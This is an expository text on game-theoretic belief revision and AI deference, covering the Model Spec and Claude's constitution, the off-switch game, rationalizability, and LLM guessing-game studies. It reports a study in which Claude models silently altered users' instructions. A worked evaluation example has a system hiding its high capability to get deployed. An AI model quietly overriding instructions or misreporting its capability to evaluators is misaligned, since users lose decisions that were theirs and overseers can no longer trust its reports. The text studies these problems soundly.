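OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. According to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should be able to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject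 to both. A new subsection of the Spec covers how the model should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's guidance on predicting what users would decide. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond if shown consequences they had overlooked or given a chance to think again. For instance, if someone asks for help sending an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI warns that doing so would mean the model is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The same approach applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI, including those in the Spec.

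As a policy for revising beliefs, this is fairly close to belief in future rationality. The model may treat the instruction as a possible mistake, but it tells the person what they may have missed and relies on their next decision. The worked example shows why this can help. If a warning cuts the person's chance of error from 45 to 20 per cent, the value of deferring rises from 1.5, which is worse than acting, to 4, which is better.

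The comparison is limited because OpenAI does not want its models to trust every instruction. Mowshowitz reports that the revised Spec lists three sources of risk: manipulation by third parties, failures by the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Any of these could explain an odd instruction. An earlier version separated misaligned goals from errors in carrying out a task, and Mowshowitz would have kept that distinction, which resembles Battigalli and De Vito's distinction between a bad plan and a slip. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases.

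Under a separate section of OpenAI's Model Spec on human oversight, the company's models should support correction and shutdown, and should report any disagreement openly. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that the Spec describes intended behaviour, and that OpenAI admits its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to treat operators, the businesses that build products on the model, much as an employee would treat a reasonably trusted employer. Claude should generally follow an operator's odd-looking instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even if unstated. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss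 the weather with customers. The airline may only want to avoid seeming to predict delays, though the instruction could look like withholding useful information.

This presumption resembles the best-rationalization principle, since Claude looks for an explanation that makes the instruction sensible. However, Anthropic wants Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt when an instruction could do more harm, whereas strong belief doesn't depend on the stakes. One reason for the difference is that Claude needs to be more confident an instruction is legitimate when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose following an instruction does 1 unit of good if it is legitimate and c units of harm if it is not. Claude should follow it only if the probability that it is legitimate is above c / (1 + c). This threshold is 50 per cent when c is 1 and 99 per cent when c is 99.

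Anthropic wants Claude to start by trusting users as one would trust an unfamiliar adult. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the best response for the whole group. This is closer to estimating behaviour from data than to assuming rationality. Claude should trust Anthropic more than operators or users, but be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

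In the off-switch game, a machine that is confident enough stops deferring to a fallible person. Anthropic instead asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to stop or correct it, even when Claude has no doubts about its own judgement, though Claude may object openly. Suppose the person errs 20 per cent of the time and the machine is 99 per cent sure that a plan is worth 10 rather than −10. If that confidence is justified, always deferring yields 1.9 less on average than acting. If the true chance that the plan is good is only 60 per cent, deferring yields 2 more. The case for a fixed priority therefore depends on how often such confidence is misplaced, which developers can't yet measure well.

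Models don't always leave decisions to people as these documents describe. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or changed the instructions without saying so in 43 per cent of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 30 per cent. The other 13 models averaged 6 per cent. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the changes by Claude models, the model admitted about three-quarters of the time that it had substituted its own judgement.

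A model that silently changes what the user asked for takes away a decision the user could have made if it had objected openly. Silent changes also conflict with Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should make clear when it is not doing everything someone asked. AlShikh's figures don't show why the models made the changes. They may have judged the users mistaken, or they may have learned to add cautious wording to legal and medical documents regardless of what the user wanted.

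## How a belief left out of the model changes the answer

In the off-switch game, the machine's best choice depends on what it believes about the person, so the model has to include that belief. Many models of interactions include no beliefs. An analyst lists the moves and payoffs, eliminates the strategies that do badly, and predicts that the agents will use the rest. This often works, but when it fails, the mistake is hard to find because the model leaves out the belief that caused it.

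### Solving a game by deleting strategies

Game theorists can define a solution by restricting what agents may believe at each point and keeping every strategy that is best under some permitted belief. They can also define one without mentioning beliefs, by comparing payoffs and deleting dominated strategies. For extensive-form rationalizability, both methods leave the same strategies if the analyst repeatedly applies the payoff test for justifiable strategies described earlier. That test compares strategies at each information set separately, and a strategy that fails it is called conditionally dominated.

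In the outside-option game, once the analyst has deleted In-B, conditional dominance also deletes R, because L is then better at the assistant's only information set. R survives ordinary strict dominance because L and R give the assistant the same payoff if the user works alone.

Shimoji and Watson proved in 1998 that repeatedly deleting conditionally dominated strategies leaves exactly the extensive-form rationalizable ones. *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper 2011, last revised 2026) illustrates the result with two players, Rowena and Colin. Rowena's first move decides whether Colin will have two options or three when they later choose simultaneously. Colin has six strategies. Four of them pick something other than the third option, M, when it is available, which no belief could justify at that point. All four are therefore conditionally dominated and deleted, but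 none is strictly dominated in the ordinary sense, because Rowena might never make M available.

Comparing payoffs can also save a lot of calculation. If an agent faces three others and everyone has ten strategies, a belief has to cover 1,000 combinations of the others' strategies, but a mixture covers only the agent's own ten strategies.

However, the deletion rule still contains an assumption about beliefs. Perea's backward dominance also compares payoffs at each information set, but it leaves In-B on the list for the point after In, so R survives. An analyst who chooses whether deletions carry over to later points, even just for convenience, is deciding whether a surprised assistant continues to treat the user as rational.

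A payoff table can also fail to show which options an agent is unaware of. Suppose that Colin does not know M exists unless Rowena tells him. When he knew about M and she withheld it, he could justify either of his remaining options, because he knew that she might pick M herself. If he has never heard of M, he thinks they are playing a smaller game in which only B makes sense for him. Rowena can predict that choice, so she does best to say nothing and pick M. Schipper shows that conditional dominance still works in such games, but the analyst must apply it to every version of the game that a player might have in mind, and carry deletions from the smaller versions over to the larger ones.

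### Cautious agents

Cautious agents never completely rule out another agent's strategy. In 2021, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proposed prudent rationalizability, a version of extensive-form rationalizability for such agents. They were concerned that the ordinary version lets a player tell an opponent about an action that would be disastrous for the player if the opponent used it, as long as the player believes the opponent won't do so. They defined prudent rationalizability by repeatedly deleting strategies, and left open whether it could be defined by narrowing down beliefs instead.

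In round 1 of the deletion procedure for the outside-option game, a cautious assistant has to give every strategy of the user a positive probability, such as 0.80 for Out, 0.18 for In-T and 0.02 for In-B. By round 2 the procedure has deleted In-B, so the assistant has to give positive probability to Out and In-T only, such as 0.80 and 0.20. This belief would have failed the test in round 1 because it gives In-B zero probability. The analyst can therefore keep deleting strategies but cannot name one belief that a cautious assistant holds in every round.

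De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, solves this with infinitesimal probabilities, like those described earlier for slips. The assistant can give 0.80 to Out, 0.20 − ε to In-T and ε to In-B, where ε is infinitesimal. It then rules nothing out, as round 1 requires, and treats In-B as infinitely less likely than Out or In-T, as round 2 requires. After In, it gives probability 1 − 5ε to a table, so it picks L.

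De Vito calls the underlying condition c-strong belief. Let E be a set of the other agents' strategies. An agent c-strongly believes E if, at every point h compatible with E and for every strategy s in E that is still possible there,

μ(not E | h) / μ(s | h) is infinitesimal.

Ordinary strong belief requires only that the agent be certain of E, while c-strong belief also requires the agent to take every strategy in E seriously before considering anything outside it. De Vito proves that requiring c-strong belief in each round's survivors leaves the same strategies in each round as the 2021 definition. Both also match iterated admissibility, the old method of repeatedly deleting every weakly dominated strategy.

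Stating the beliefs reveals an assumption that the deletion method leaves unstated. Some strategies are best replies to a belief that extensive-form rationalizability permits, but not to any cautious belief. An observer who sees a move that no cautious and fully sophisticated player would make has to decide which quality the player lacks. On De Vito's interpretation, an observer under prudent rationalizability always keeps believing that the player is cautious and gives up some of the belief in their sophistication. Someone who routinely uses iterated admissibility may not want to prioritize caution this way.

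The choice can affect the outcome of a game. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper conjectured that caution could only narrow the set of possible outcomes. According to Schipper, Catonini showed in 2024 that iterated admissibility can allow outcomes that extensive-form rationalizability excludes, although this never happens when all players move once, at the same time. The conjecture is therefore false, because iterated admissibility and prudent rationalizability coincide.

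### A user missing from the list

Analysts who do state the agents' beliefs can still leave one out. In the outside-option game, removing the user who expects L from the type space makes Out consistent with forward induction. The table shows how this happens in Battigalli and Siniscalchi's example.

| | Full list of users | Shortened list |
|---|---|---|
| Users on the list | One expects L, one expects R | One expects R |
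| What a rational user does | In-T if expecting L, Out if expecting R | Out |
| Could a rational user have chosen In? | Yes, the one who expects L | No |
| What strong belief in the user's rationality requires after In | Certainty of a table | Nothing |
| Reply of an assistant with that belief | L | R |
| What a rational user who foresees this reply does | In-T | Out |

Shortening the list adds an assumption that the analyst may not have intended, that everybody is certain no rational user ever comes in. An analyst who checked the list entry by entry would find nothing wrong, because the beliefs on it are consistent with one another and the assistant meets the definition of strongly believing in the user's rationality. Every remaining user and assistant also has the same strategies and the same beliefs, at every level, as on the full list.

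The shortened list of possible beliefs allows an outcome that the full list rules out, because strong belief in a combined claim does not require strong belief in its parts. Every user on the shortened list expects R, so "the user is rational" amounts to "the user is rational and expects R", and the move In refutes this combined claim. On the full list, In refutes only the claim about what the user expects, and the assistant must still believe that the user is rational.

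Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid the problem by using belief-complete type spaces, which contain every possible system of beliefs. Stalnaker and Oliver Board use a different kind of model. Nobody had shown that complete versions of it exist, so their results require the model to be "sufficiently rich". Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that what counts as rich enough depends on the payoffs and on the solution being studied. An analyst who models only a short list of beliefs would therefore have to check that list again for every new game.

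Because conditional dominance doesn't use a list of types, the modeler can't omit one by accident, but also can't represent a situation in which a short list of types is correct.

### When the context rules a belief out

Battigalli and Friedenberg study such situations. Suppose everyone knows that people drive on the right and that nobody wants an accident, but Ann sees Bob driving on the left. His behaviour would be rational only if he expected her to drive on the left too. Nobody in that society would expect this, so Ann can't explain his behaviour as rational.

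Their main example has the payoffs of the outside-option game and a social convention about who gets their way. For the user and the assistant, the convention would be that an assistant always picks its own favourite format, prose. Everyone believes this, believes that everyone else believes it, and would keep believing it after any move. A rational user then works alone. If the user comes in anyway, the assistant must conclude that the user is irrational, because it cannot suppose that the user was hoping for a table. It may well reply with prose, as the convention predicts.

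Formally, this is the same shortened list of beliefs, but here people in the society really do not hold the omitted belief. The convention must still hold after a move that seems to break it. If a user's arrival would make the assistant doubt that users expect prose, the context has not ruled out that the user expects a table, and the usual forward-induction argument applies. An analyst therefore needs to know both what people expect and whether they would give up that expectation after a surprise.

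Battigalli and Friedenberg also ask what an outsider can predict who sees only the game tree and does not know the context. They define an extensive-form best response set, which contains some strategies for each player and meets three conditions:

1. Each strategy in the set is sequentially rational under some conditional probability system.
2. Under that system, the player strongly believes that the others will use strategies in the set.
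3. Any other strategy that is also sequentially rational under that system belongs to the set too.

They prove that rationality and common strong belief in rationality, in any context, lead to a set of this kind, and that every such set fits some context. The outside-option game has three:

| User | Assistant | A context that fits |
|---|---|---|
| In-T | L | No belief is ruled out |
| Out | R | Users expect prose, and assistants expect a user who comes in to pick prose |
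| Out | L or R | Users expect prose, and assistants may expect either format from a user who comes in |

An outsider who knows nothing about the context can therefore rule out only In-B. Strong belief in rationality gives a single answer when every belief is possible, but for this outsider it predicts no more in this game than common initial belief in rationality does.

Another game in the same paper shows why the third condition is necessary. Ann can take a payoff of 2 or come in. If she comes in, she and Bob choose simultaneously. The table lists her payoff first. Bob also has a third option that always gives both of them 0, so he never uses it.

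| After Ann comes in | Bob picks Left | Bob picks Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ann picks Up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Ann picks Middle | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Ann picks Down | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Taking the 2 is best for Ann only if she thinks Left and Centre equally likely. But that belief makes coming in to play Up or Middle just as good, at an average of 2. Bob can therefore explain her coming in as a plan to play Up or Middle, and he should pick Centre against either. Ann then has no reason to think Left likely, so she can no longer justify the belief that made taking the 2 best. An analyst who recorded her strategy but not the belief behind it would miss this and accept a prediction that no context supports.

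### A test that the system misunderstands

In the examples so far, the agents agree about which game they are playing, but an AI system under evaluation may be wrong about this. In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) work through an invented case in which a person tests whether a system is honest, while the system thinks the person is testing it for dangerous capabilities.

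The analysis starts from multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), which are graphs whose nodes stand for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and whose arrows show what affects what and what each agent sees when it decides. Using an ordinary MAID means assuming that every agent knows the diagram is correct, knows that the others know this, and so on. The version with incomplete information replaces the diagram with a list of possible models. Each model contains a diagram and the probabilities that every agent would give to the models on the list. Because those models also specify beliefs, a short list can represent an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

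In the evaluation game, the system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The system knows its capability and reports either "low" or "high". The person then decides whether to deploy it.

| | The real test | The test the system imagines |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The true capability and the report | Only the report |
| Person's payoff from deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if capability is low, −5 if it is high |
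| Person's payoff from not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| System's payoff | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | 1 if deployed, −1 if not |

The person understands the real test and knows what the system wrongly believes about it. The system is certain of its own version and thinks the person is certain of it too.

The real test has an equilibrium in which the system tells the truth and the person deploys it exactly when it tells the truth. The imagined test has an equilibrium in which the system always reports "low" and the person deploys it exactly when it reports "low". The person deploys it because a report that never varies carries no information, and deploying is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average.

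If each side acts on its own understanding, the system always reports "low" and the person deploys it only if the report is true. A system with high capability hides its capability because it expects to be deployed, but the person turns it down. The system expects a payoff of 1 and gets 0.8 on average. The person gets 0.9, but would have gotten 1 with an honest system.

A model of either test alone would predict the wrong outcome. An evaluator who modeled only the real test would predict honesty, and one who modeled only the imagined test would predict that highly capable systems hide their capability and get deployed. The actual behavior is not an equilibrium of the real test, because a highly capable system would gain there by telling the truth. It is not an equilibrium of the imagined test either, because the person's actual strategy requires checking the report against the truth, which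 they can't do in that test.

The usual way to model such differences, which goes back to Harsanyi, assumes a common prior. All the agents start from the same probabilities over the possible situations and then update them on their private information. Let H stand for the real test and A for the imagined one. A common prior p would have to satisfy, for each agent,

p(H) = P(H | H) × p(H) + P(H | A) × p(A),

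where P(H | X) is the probability that the agent gives to H when the true situation is X. The system gives H probability 0 in both situations, so p(H) must be 0. But the person's beliefs have to come from the same p, and the person is certain of H. No common prior fits.

Foxabbott and colleagues quote a textbook in which Maschler, Solan and Zamir state that the beliefs compatible with a common prior form a set of measure zero among all possible beliefs. Beliefs picked at random would almost never be compatible with one. This is weaker support than it sounds, because real agents do not get their beliefs at random, and shared experience can bring those beliefs closer together. But shared experience cannot produce a common prior as long as one agent completely rules out what another is certain of.

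### Why equilibrium allows an irrational evaluator

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that games of this kind still have Nash equilibria if they are finite and the agents have perfect recall. But they argue that these equilibria describe the agents badly. A strategy for the person must cover both tests, including the imagined one that the person knows is not taking place. The person gives that test probability 0, so their behaviour in it doesn't affect their expected payoff, and any behaviour there counts as a best reply, even deploying at random.

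In one equilibrium, therefore, the system always reports "low", and the person deploys honest systems in the real test and chooses at random in the imagined one. The system, however, believes that the imagined test is real and that the person is rational. If both beliefs were true, the person should always deploy a system that always reports "low". In this equilibrium the system instead expects someone it considers rational to choose at random, and nothing explains why it would expect this.

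The model also no longer gives a definite prediction of what the system will report. If the person's choice in the imagined test is random, the system expects the same chance of deployment whatever it reports. Telling the truth, lying and reporting at random are then equally good replies, and each can be part of an equilibrium. Sequential rationality solves a similar problem by restricting what an agent can choose at points it does not expect to reach. Here the unrestricted choices are in a whole game that one agent has ruled out and another believes in.

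Foxabbott and colleagues repair this by cutting the beliefs off at a finite depth and solving from the bottom up. At the lowest level, the model fixes what everybody else does, so only one agent has a decision to make. The analyst finds that agent's best choice, puts it into the model in place of the agent's beliefs, and repeats the step one level up. For the evaluation game they use three levels:

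1. The system thinks that the person expects it to report truthfully. In the imagined test, the person's only best reply is to deploy after "low" and refuse after "high".
2. Expecting this, the system always reports "low" and believes it will always be deployed.
3. The person knows that the system reasons this way and expects "low" every time. They see the true capability and deploy the system only if the report is true.

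This gives the intuitive prediction, and every choice is now a best reply to a stated belief. Foxabbott and colleagues say that the method guarantees common knowledge of rationality. At the lowest level, though, the system thinks the person expects it to be truthful even when lying would get it deployed. The person it imagines therefore does not treat it as a rational agent. Foxabbott and colleagues themselves suggest this as one possible reason why the person would expect it to be truthful.

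The answer also depends on that lowest belief, much as level-k predictions depend on level 0. If the system thinks the person expects random reports, it will expect the person to treat any report as uninformative and deploy regardless, for an average of 0.4. The system would then be indifferent between its reports, and the prediction that it hides its capability would no longer follow.

Unexpected observations are a further difficulty. The method assumes "open-mindedness", meaning that whenever an agent has to choose, at least one model it considers possible contains that decision. It also averages payoffs given what the agent has observed, which works only if the observation had positive probability. If the lowest level instead had the person expecting "low" every time, a report of "high" would have probability 0 and would not determine what to believe about the capability. The analyst would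 then also need a rule for revising beliefs.

A system that made another choice after being rejected would also need a belief about why it was rejected. It had been certain that reporting "low" would get it deployed. It could now conclude either that the person had made a mistake or that it had misunderstood the test, and each conclusion would lead it to behave differently in the next evaluation.

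### Beliefs that a model can leave out

Battigalli and colleagues show that an analyst can usually leave open which of the opening section's three standards for conditional beliefs an agent meets. The middle standard, unlike the loosest, requires an agent to hold the same belief about others whenever it has the same information about them.

Their example is a game between Isa and Joe, who always get the same payoff. Isa starts left or right while Joe either quits or continues. If he continues, Isa sees this and may stop or go on. If she goes on, Joe picks red or blue without knowing which way she started. (The colours replace the paper's labels.)

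| | Isa started left | Isa started right |
|---|---|---|
| Joe quits | 6 | 6 |
| Joe continues and Isa stops | 2 | 4 |
| Isa goes on and Joe picks red | 5 | 0 |
| Isa goes on and Joe picks blue | 0 | 8 |

Suppose Isa is certain that Joe will quit, but he continues. Let q be the probability she now gives to red. If she started left, continuing is worth 5q, so stopping is best when q is at most 0.4. If she started right, continuing is worth 8(1 − q), so stopping is best when q is at least 0.5. She has learned the same thing about Joe either way, so the middle standard requires the same q. No single q makes stopping best on both sides, but the loosest standard lets her use a different q on each.

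The difference doesn't affect which strategies Isa could rationally use. She can make only one first move, so what she would have believed after the other move doesn't affect her plan. "Left, then stop" needs a low q after left, and "right, then stop" needs a high q after right. Under any of the standards, each plan has a belief that supports it.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that this holds for extensive-form rationalizability in every finite game with perfect recall. If a strategy can reach two information sets and one comes before the other, ordinary updating links the beliefs at them. If neither comes first, the two sets follow from observations of the other players that could not both occur, so the beliefs need no link. The analyst can therefore always fill in the remaining beliefs so that they meet the strictest standard. The result also covers common initial belief in rationality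 and, in games where everyone sees all past moves, backwards rationalizability.

An agent therefore does not have to foresee what it would believe after every possible surprise. Battigalli and colleagues describe a "partially introspective" agent, which knows its current beliefs, plans for the events it considers possible, and forms a new belief and plan when something unexpected happens. As far as these theories can predict, an AI system that worked like this would make the same choices as one that had prepared a belief for every contingency. Other agents still have to predict what it would do when surprised, as Ann must with Bob in the Centipede game.

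Beliefs that meet only the looser standards can still form a strange cycle. An agent might think red more likely than blue when it knows the answer is red or blue, blue more likely than green when it knows the answer is blue or green, and green more likely than red when it knows the answer is green or red. The middle standard allows this cycle, but the strictest forbids it. Battigalli and colleagues cite work by Catonini suggesting that agents who violate the strictest standard may be prone to harmful choices in the long run, so the standards are not equivalent for every purpose.

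The main exception arises when context restricts what agents believe after a surprise. Suppose everyone knows that Joe initially expects Isa to start left and then stop, and that if she starts left and he continues, she will be certain he is going to pick blue. By the middle standard, Isa must be equally certain of blue if she started right, so she goes on, hoping for 8. By the loosest standard, she may think red likely after starting right, so "right, then stop" remains possible. Joe quits under either standard, but the choice of standard changes the prediction of what Isa would do if he continued.

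A model that restricts only initial beliefs, such as what a convention leads people to expect at the outset, can leave the standard unstated without causing this problem. The standard matters once the model also specifies what people would conclude from a particular surprise. A developer who tells an assistant how to interpret one kind of unexpected behaviour adds such a restriction, and should decide whether it also applies where the assistant has the same information about the user but has itself acted differently. The standard also matters for outsiders. In a modified version of Isa and Joe's game, one of Joe's strategies belongs to an extensive-form best response set under the loosest standard but to none under the middle one.

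Bonanno (2014), in *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction*, leaves out still more, using models with no strategies and no plans for revising beliefs. The models list possible courses of play and specify, for each moment, only what the agent choosing at that moment believes about what has happened and what would follow from each available action. An agent is rational if it does not believe that some other action would guarantee it a better outcome. The model represents what Bob would think after an unexpected move by Ann as what he does think in a different course of play.

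Bonanno assumes that agents choose rationally, believe that later choices will be rational, believe that later agents will believe this too, and so on. The possible outcomes are exactly those that remain after deleting dominated actions, beginning with the last decisions and working back to the start. Bonanno describes the assumption as conceptually the same as Perea's common belief in future rationality. Leaving out beliefs about unreached points matters little here because the theory concerns only choices still to come. Forward induction would be harder to express this way because it involves interpreting a move by comparing it with what the agent gave up.

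The omission affects the result even in the outside-option game. Bonanno's procedure deletes nothing, not even the course of play in which the user comes in and picks prose (In-B). Coming in is reasonable if the user expects a table, picking prose is reasonable if the user expects prose, and the model does not require the user to hold the same expectation at both moments. Perea's procedure removes In-B because it evaluates the two choices together, as one strategy.

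## What language models expect of people and of other models

A developer who wants a model to have suitable beliefs about other agents needs to know what the model already expects of them. Researchers can estimate this from games in which choosing well requires predicting what the other players will do. The most direct evidence comes from a guessing game that economists have used for about three decades.

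### The two-thirds guessing game

Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 66.7, and no higher guess makes sense. If every player realizes this, no one guesses above 66.7, so the target can't be above 44.4. Repeating the argument lowers the limit to 0, which is the equilibrium guess.

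A player who understands all this may still have good reason to guess above 0, because 0 does well only if the others also guess close to 0. In a large group, the best guess is two-thirds of the average the player expects, so a guess of 20 suggests that the player expects an average of 30. In level-k terms, level 0 players guess at random and average 50, and players at levels 1, 2 and 3 guess about 33, 22 and 15. In Nagel's 1995 experiments, people's first guesses averaged about 37, so the best reply to them was about 25.

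A guess therefore shows how low a player expects the others to go, but not why.

### Lower guesses against AIs than against people

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three otherwise identical prompts described the opponents as humans, as other AI models, or as "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times, for a total of 4,200 trials, and explained its reasoning before giving a number. The table shows the range of the models' median guesses.

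| Pattern | Models | Against people | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually 0 against AIs (including o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 12 | 12.5–22 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower against AIs, with less convergence on 0 (including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 9 | 14.9–22 | 1–15 | 0–11 |
| No difference, or an inconsistent one (including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) | 7 | 0–50 | 0–50 | 0–50 |

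For the 21 models in the first two rows, the typical guess was 20 against people, 0 against other AIs and 0 against models like themselves. Kim reports that all 21 guessed lower against other AIs than against people, but selected them partly for that reason. Across all 28 models, 23 guessed significantly lower against other AIs. The other five were mostly older or smaller models, including two that gave the same guess against every type of opponent (33 for one and 22 for the other).

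A guess of 20 implies that people will average about 30, but Nagel's participants averaged 37. If anything, the models expected slightly more strategic reasoning from people than people show, although Kim concludes that they have strong expectations of "human inferiority in strategic reasoning". Their expectations of other AIs were further off in one respect. If all 28 models had played each other, their average guesses against AIs would have made the target about 6, so a guess of 0 would have been too low.

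### Whether the guesses show self-awareness

Kim defines self-awareness as the capacity to reason differently about different types of opponent, and concludes that the 21 models have it. The definition concerns behaviour, and Kim does not claim that the models are conscious. But a model can expect less of people than of AIs without any self-knowledge, just as a chess player can expect less of beginners than of grandmasters.

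The comparison between other AIs and AIs "like you" is more relevant, and it shows only a small difference. The typical gap between the medians was 0, and the average gap was 1.15 points. Kim points out that models already guessing 0 could not go lower, and that 20 of the 21 had a lower average guess against models like themselves. However, "like you" also implies that a model's opponents will probably follow the same argument it is following, which is a reason to guess lower even without any information about how it usually behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 6 against models like itself. That guess makes sense if such models average 9, so its prediction of its own behaviour was not very accurate.

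The zeros may also come from memory. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a theoretical paper, argues that models retrieve the solutions of famous games from their training text instead of working them out. If so, the word "AI" could prompt a model to recall the textbook solution, and "humans" could prompt it to recall the results of experiments with people. Or the models may have absorbed the stereotype that computers are perfectly logical. Kim's data fit all of these explanations.

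The wording of the prompts is also unclear. The prompts printed in Kim's methods section mention "AI models", but the results section describes the opponents as "advanced AI models". If the prompts did include "advanced", that word alone could have lowered the guesses. Kim acknowledges that the results may depend on the exact phrasing and may not carry over to other tasks.

Kim warns that models with these expectations may discount what people tell them. The guesses are weak evidence for this, because someone who guesses 37 in a number game may still know exactly what they want from an assistant. The off-switch game depends instead on how often a person misjudges a plan.

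### What people expect of language models

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, ran the reverse experiment in April 2024. Seventy-two students played the guessing game in groups of three for a £3 prize, which tied winners split. Each student chose a number against two other students and later chose one against ChatGPT and Claude. They learned no results until the end.

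| | Against two students | Against two language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Share guessing 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |

Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18 points, while 38 per cent guessed higher, by an average of 7. Much of the overall shift came from the extra guesses of zero. Without them, the averages were 30.5 and 27.2.

Because every student faced people first, some may have understood the game better by the time they faced the models. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several versions of the game before the comparable round against people. The difference in those sessions was 4.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that people expect deeper reasoning from language models than from each other.

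Eleven students guessed 0 against the models. In their written explanations, six said the models could reason their way to 0, and four others expected everybody to cooperate by choosing 0 and sharing the prize. The same guess can reflect an expectation of rationality or of cooperation, which is another reason to interpret Kim's zeros cautiously.

Both expectations were wrong, because ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 each chose 50 when Barak and Costa-Gomes gave them the game. The mistake did not make the students lose, since any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50 in a group of three. With guesses of 0, 50 and 50, for instance, the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. The students could not have learned from winning that they had misjudged the models.

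The experiment also makes the best guess against people harder to determine, because Kim's prompts do not specify whether the human opponents know they are facing an AI. If they know, they may guess lower than they would against each other, so a model should guess lower too.

### Being told how others reason, and working it out

A model can learn about other agents from their moves as well as from a description of them. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, compared these two sources using Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They adapted three familiar games and invented a fourth, partly so that the models could not rely on memorized answers. They also designed the games so that different levels of reasoning lead to different actions.

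In one game, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive what they request. A player also gets a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 for requesting exactly 1 less. A level-0 player requests 70. A level-1 player makes the best reply to that, 68, which earns 92 with the bonus, and a level-2 player makes the best reply to 68, which is 66. Each further level lowers the request by 2, until a level-10 player requests 50.

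In some trials, Zhang and Sarkar told the models how deeply their opponent reasoned. In others, the models had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation. The table shows how often the models gave the right reply. For the trials that required inference, it includes only those with the least random histories.

| Game | Told: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Told: other three models | Inferred: all four models |
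|---|---|---|---|
| Request from 50 to 70 | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Demands on a shared total | 49% | 84–88% | 1–3% |
| New five-player game | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

Most of the models could reason about an opponent's level when they knew it, even in games with unfamiliar numbers. This suggests that they do not only retrieve textbook solutions, but it does not show what produced Kim's zeros. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually missed by one level, because it calculated each reply correctly but took too few steps.

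Inferring the level from past moves was much harder in some games than in others. An assistant may therefore treat a user suitably after reading an accurate description of them, but misjudge the same user after observing their behavior.

Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extract the expectations that each model stated in its reasoning. When the models knew the opponent's level, their actions almost always fitted these expectations. But when they had to infer the level of the deepest-reasoning opponents, they usually identified it correctly, yet wrongly fell back on the level-0 action in 64 of 80 trials.

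All four models did better when their reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in only 6 per cent of trials, and was right in 40 per cent of those and 19 per cent of the rest. Models may reason this way more often when a case is easy, so the comparison doesn't show that the reasoning caused the better results.

Earlier models seem to have adjusted less to their opponents. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated reasoning levels for six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from their choices in 15 small games. Each model's estimated level was around 1 and changed little across opponents.

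### Expectations during repeated games

Even a model with reasonable initial expectations may fail to change them as play continues. Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that models pick a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and then stick to it. The evidence comes from Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all old and small by current standards.

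In the main test, groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. People in the comparison data reduced their contributions by about 0.9 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose on average by 0.1 to 0.2 tokens per round.

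Teo takes this as a sign that the models did not update their beliefs. But each group consisted of copies of the same model with the same settings, and if all the copies contribute steadily, none gets any evidence that should change its expectations. People's contributions may fall because they discover that others are giving less than they hoped. In a separate test, Teo gave the largest model the others' average contribution, and it raised its own by about half a token or more for each extra token from them.

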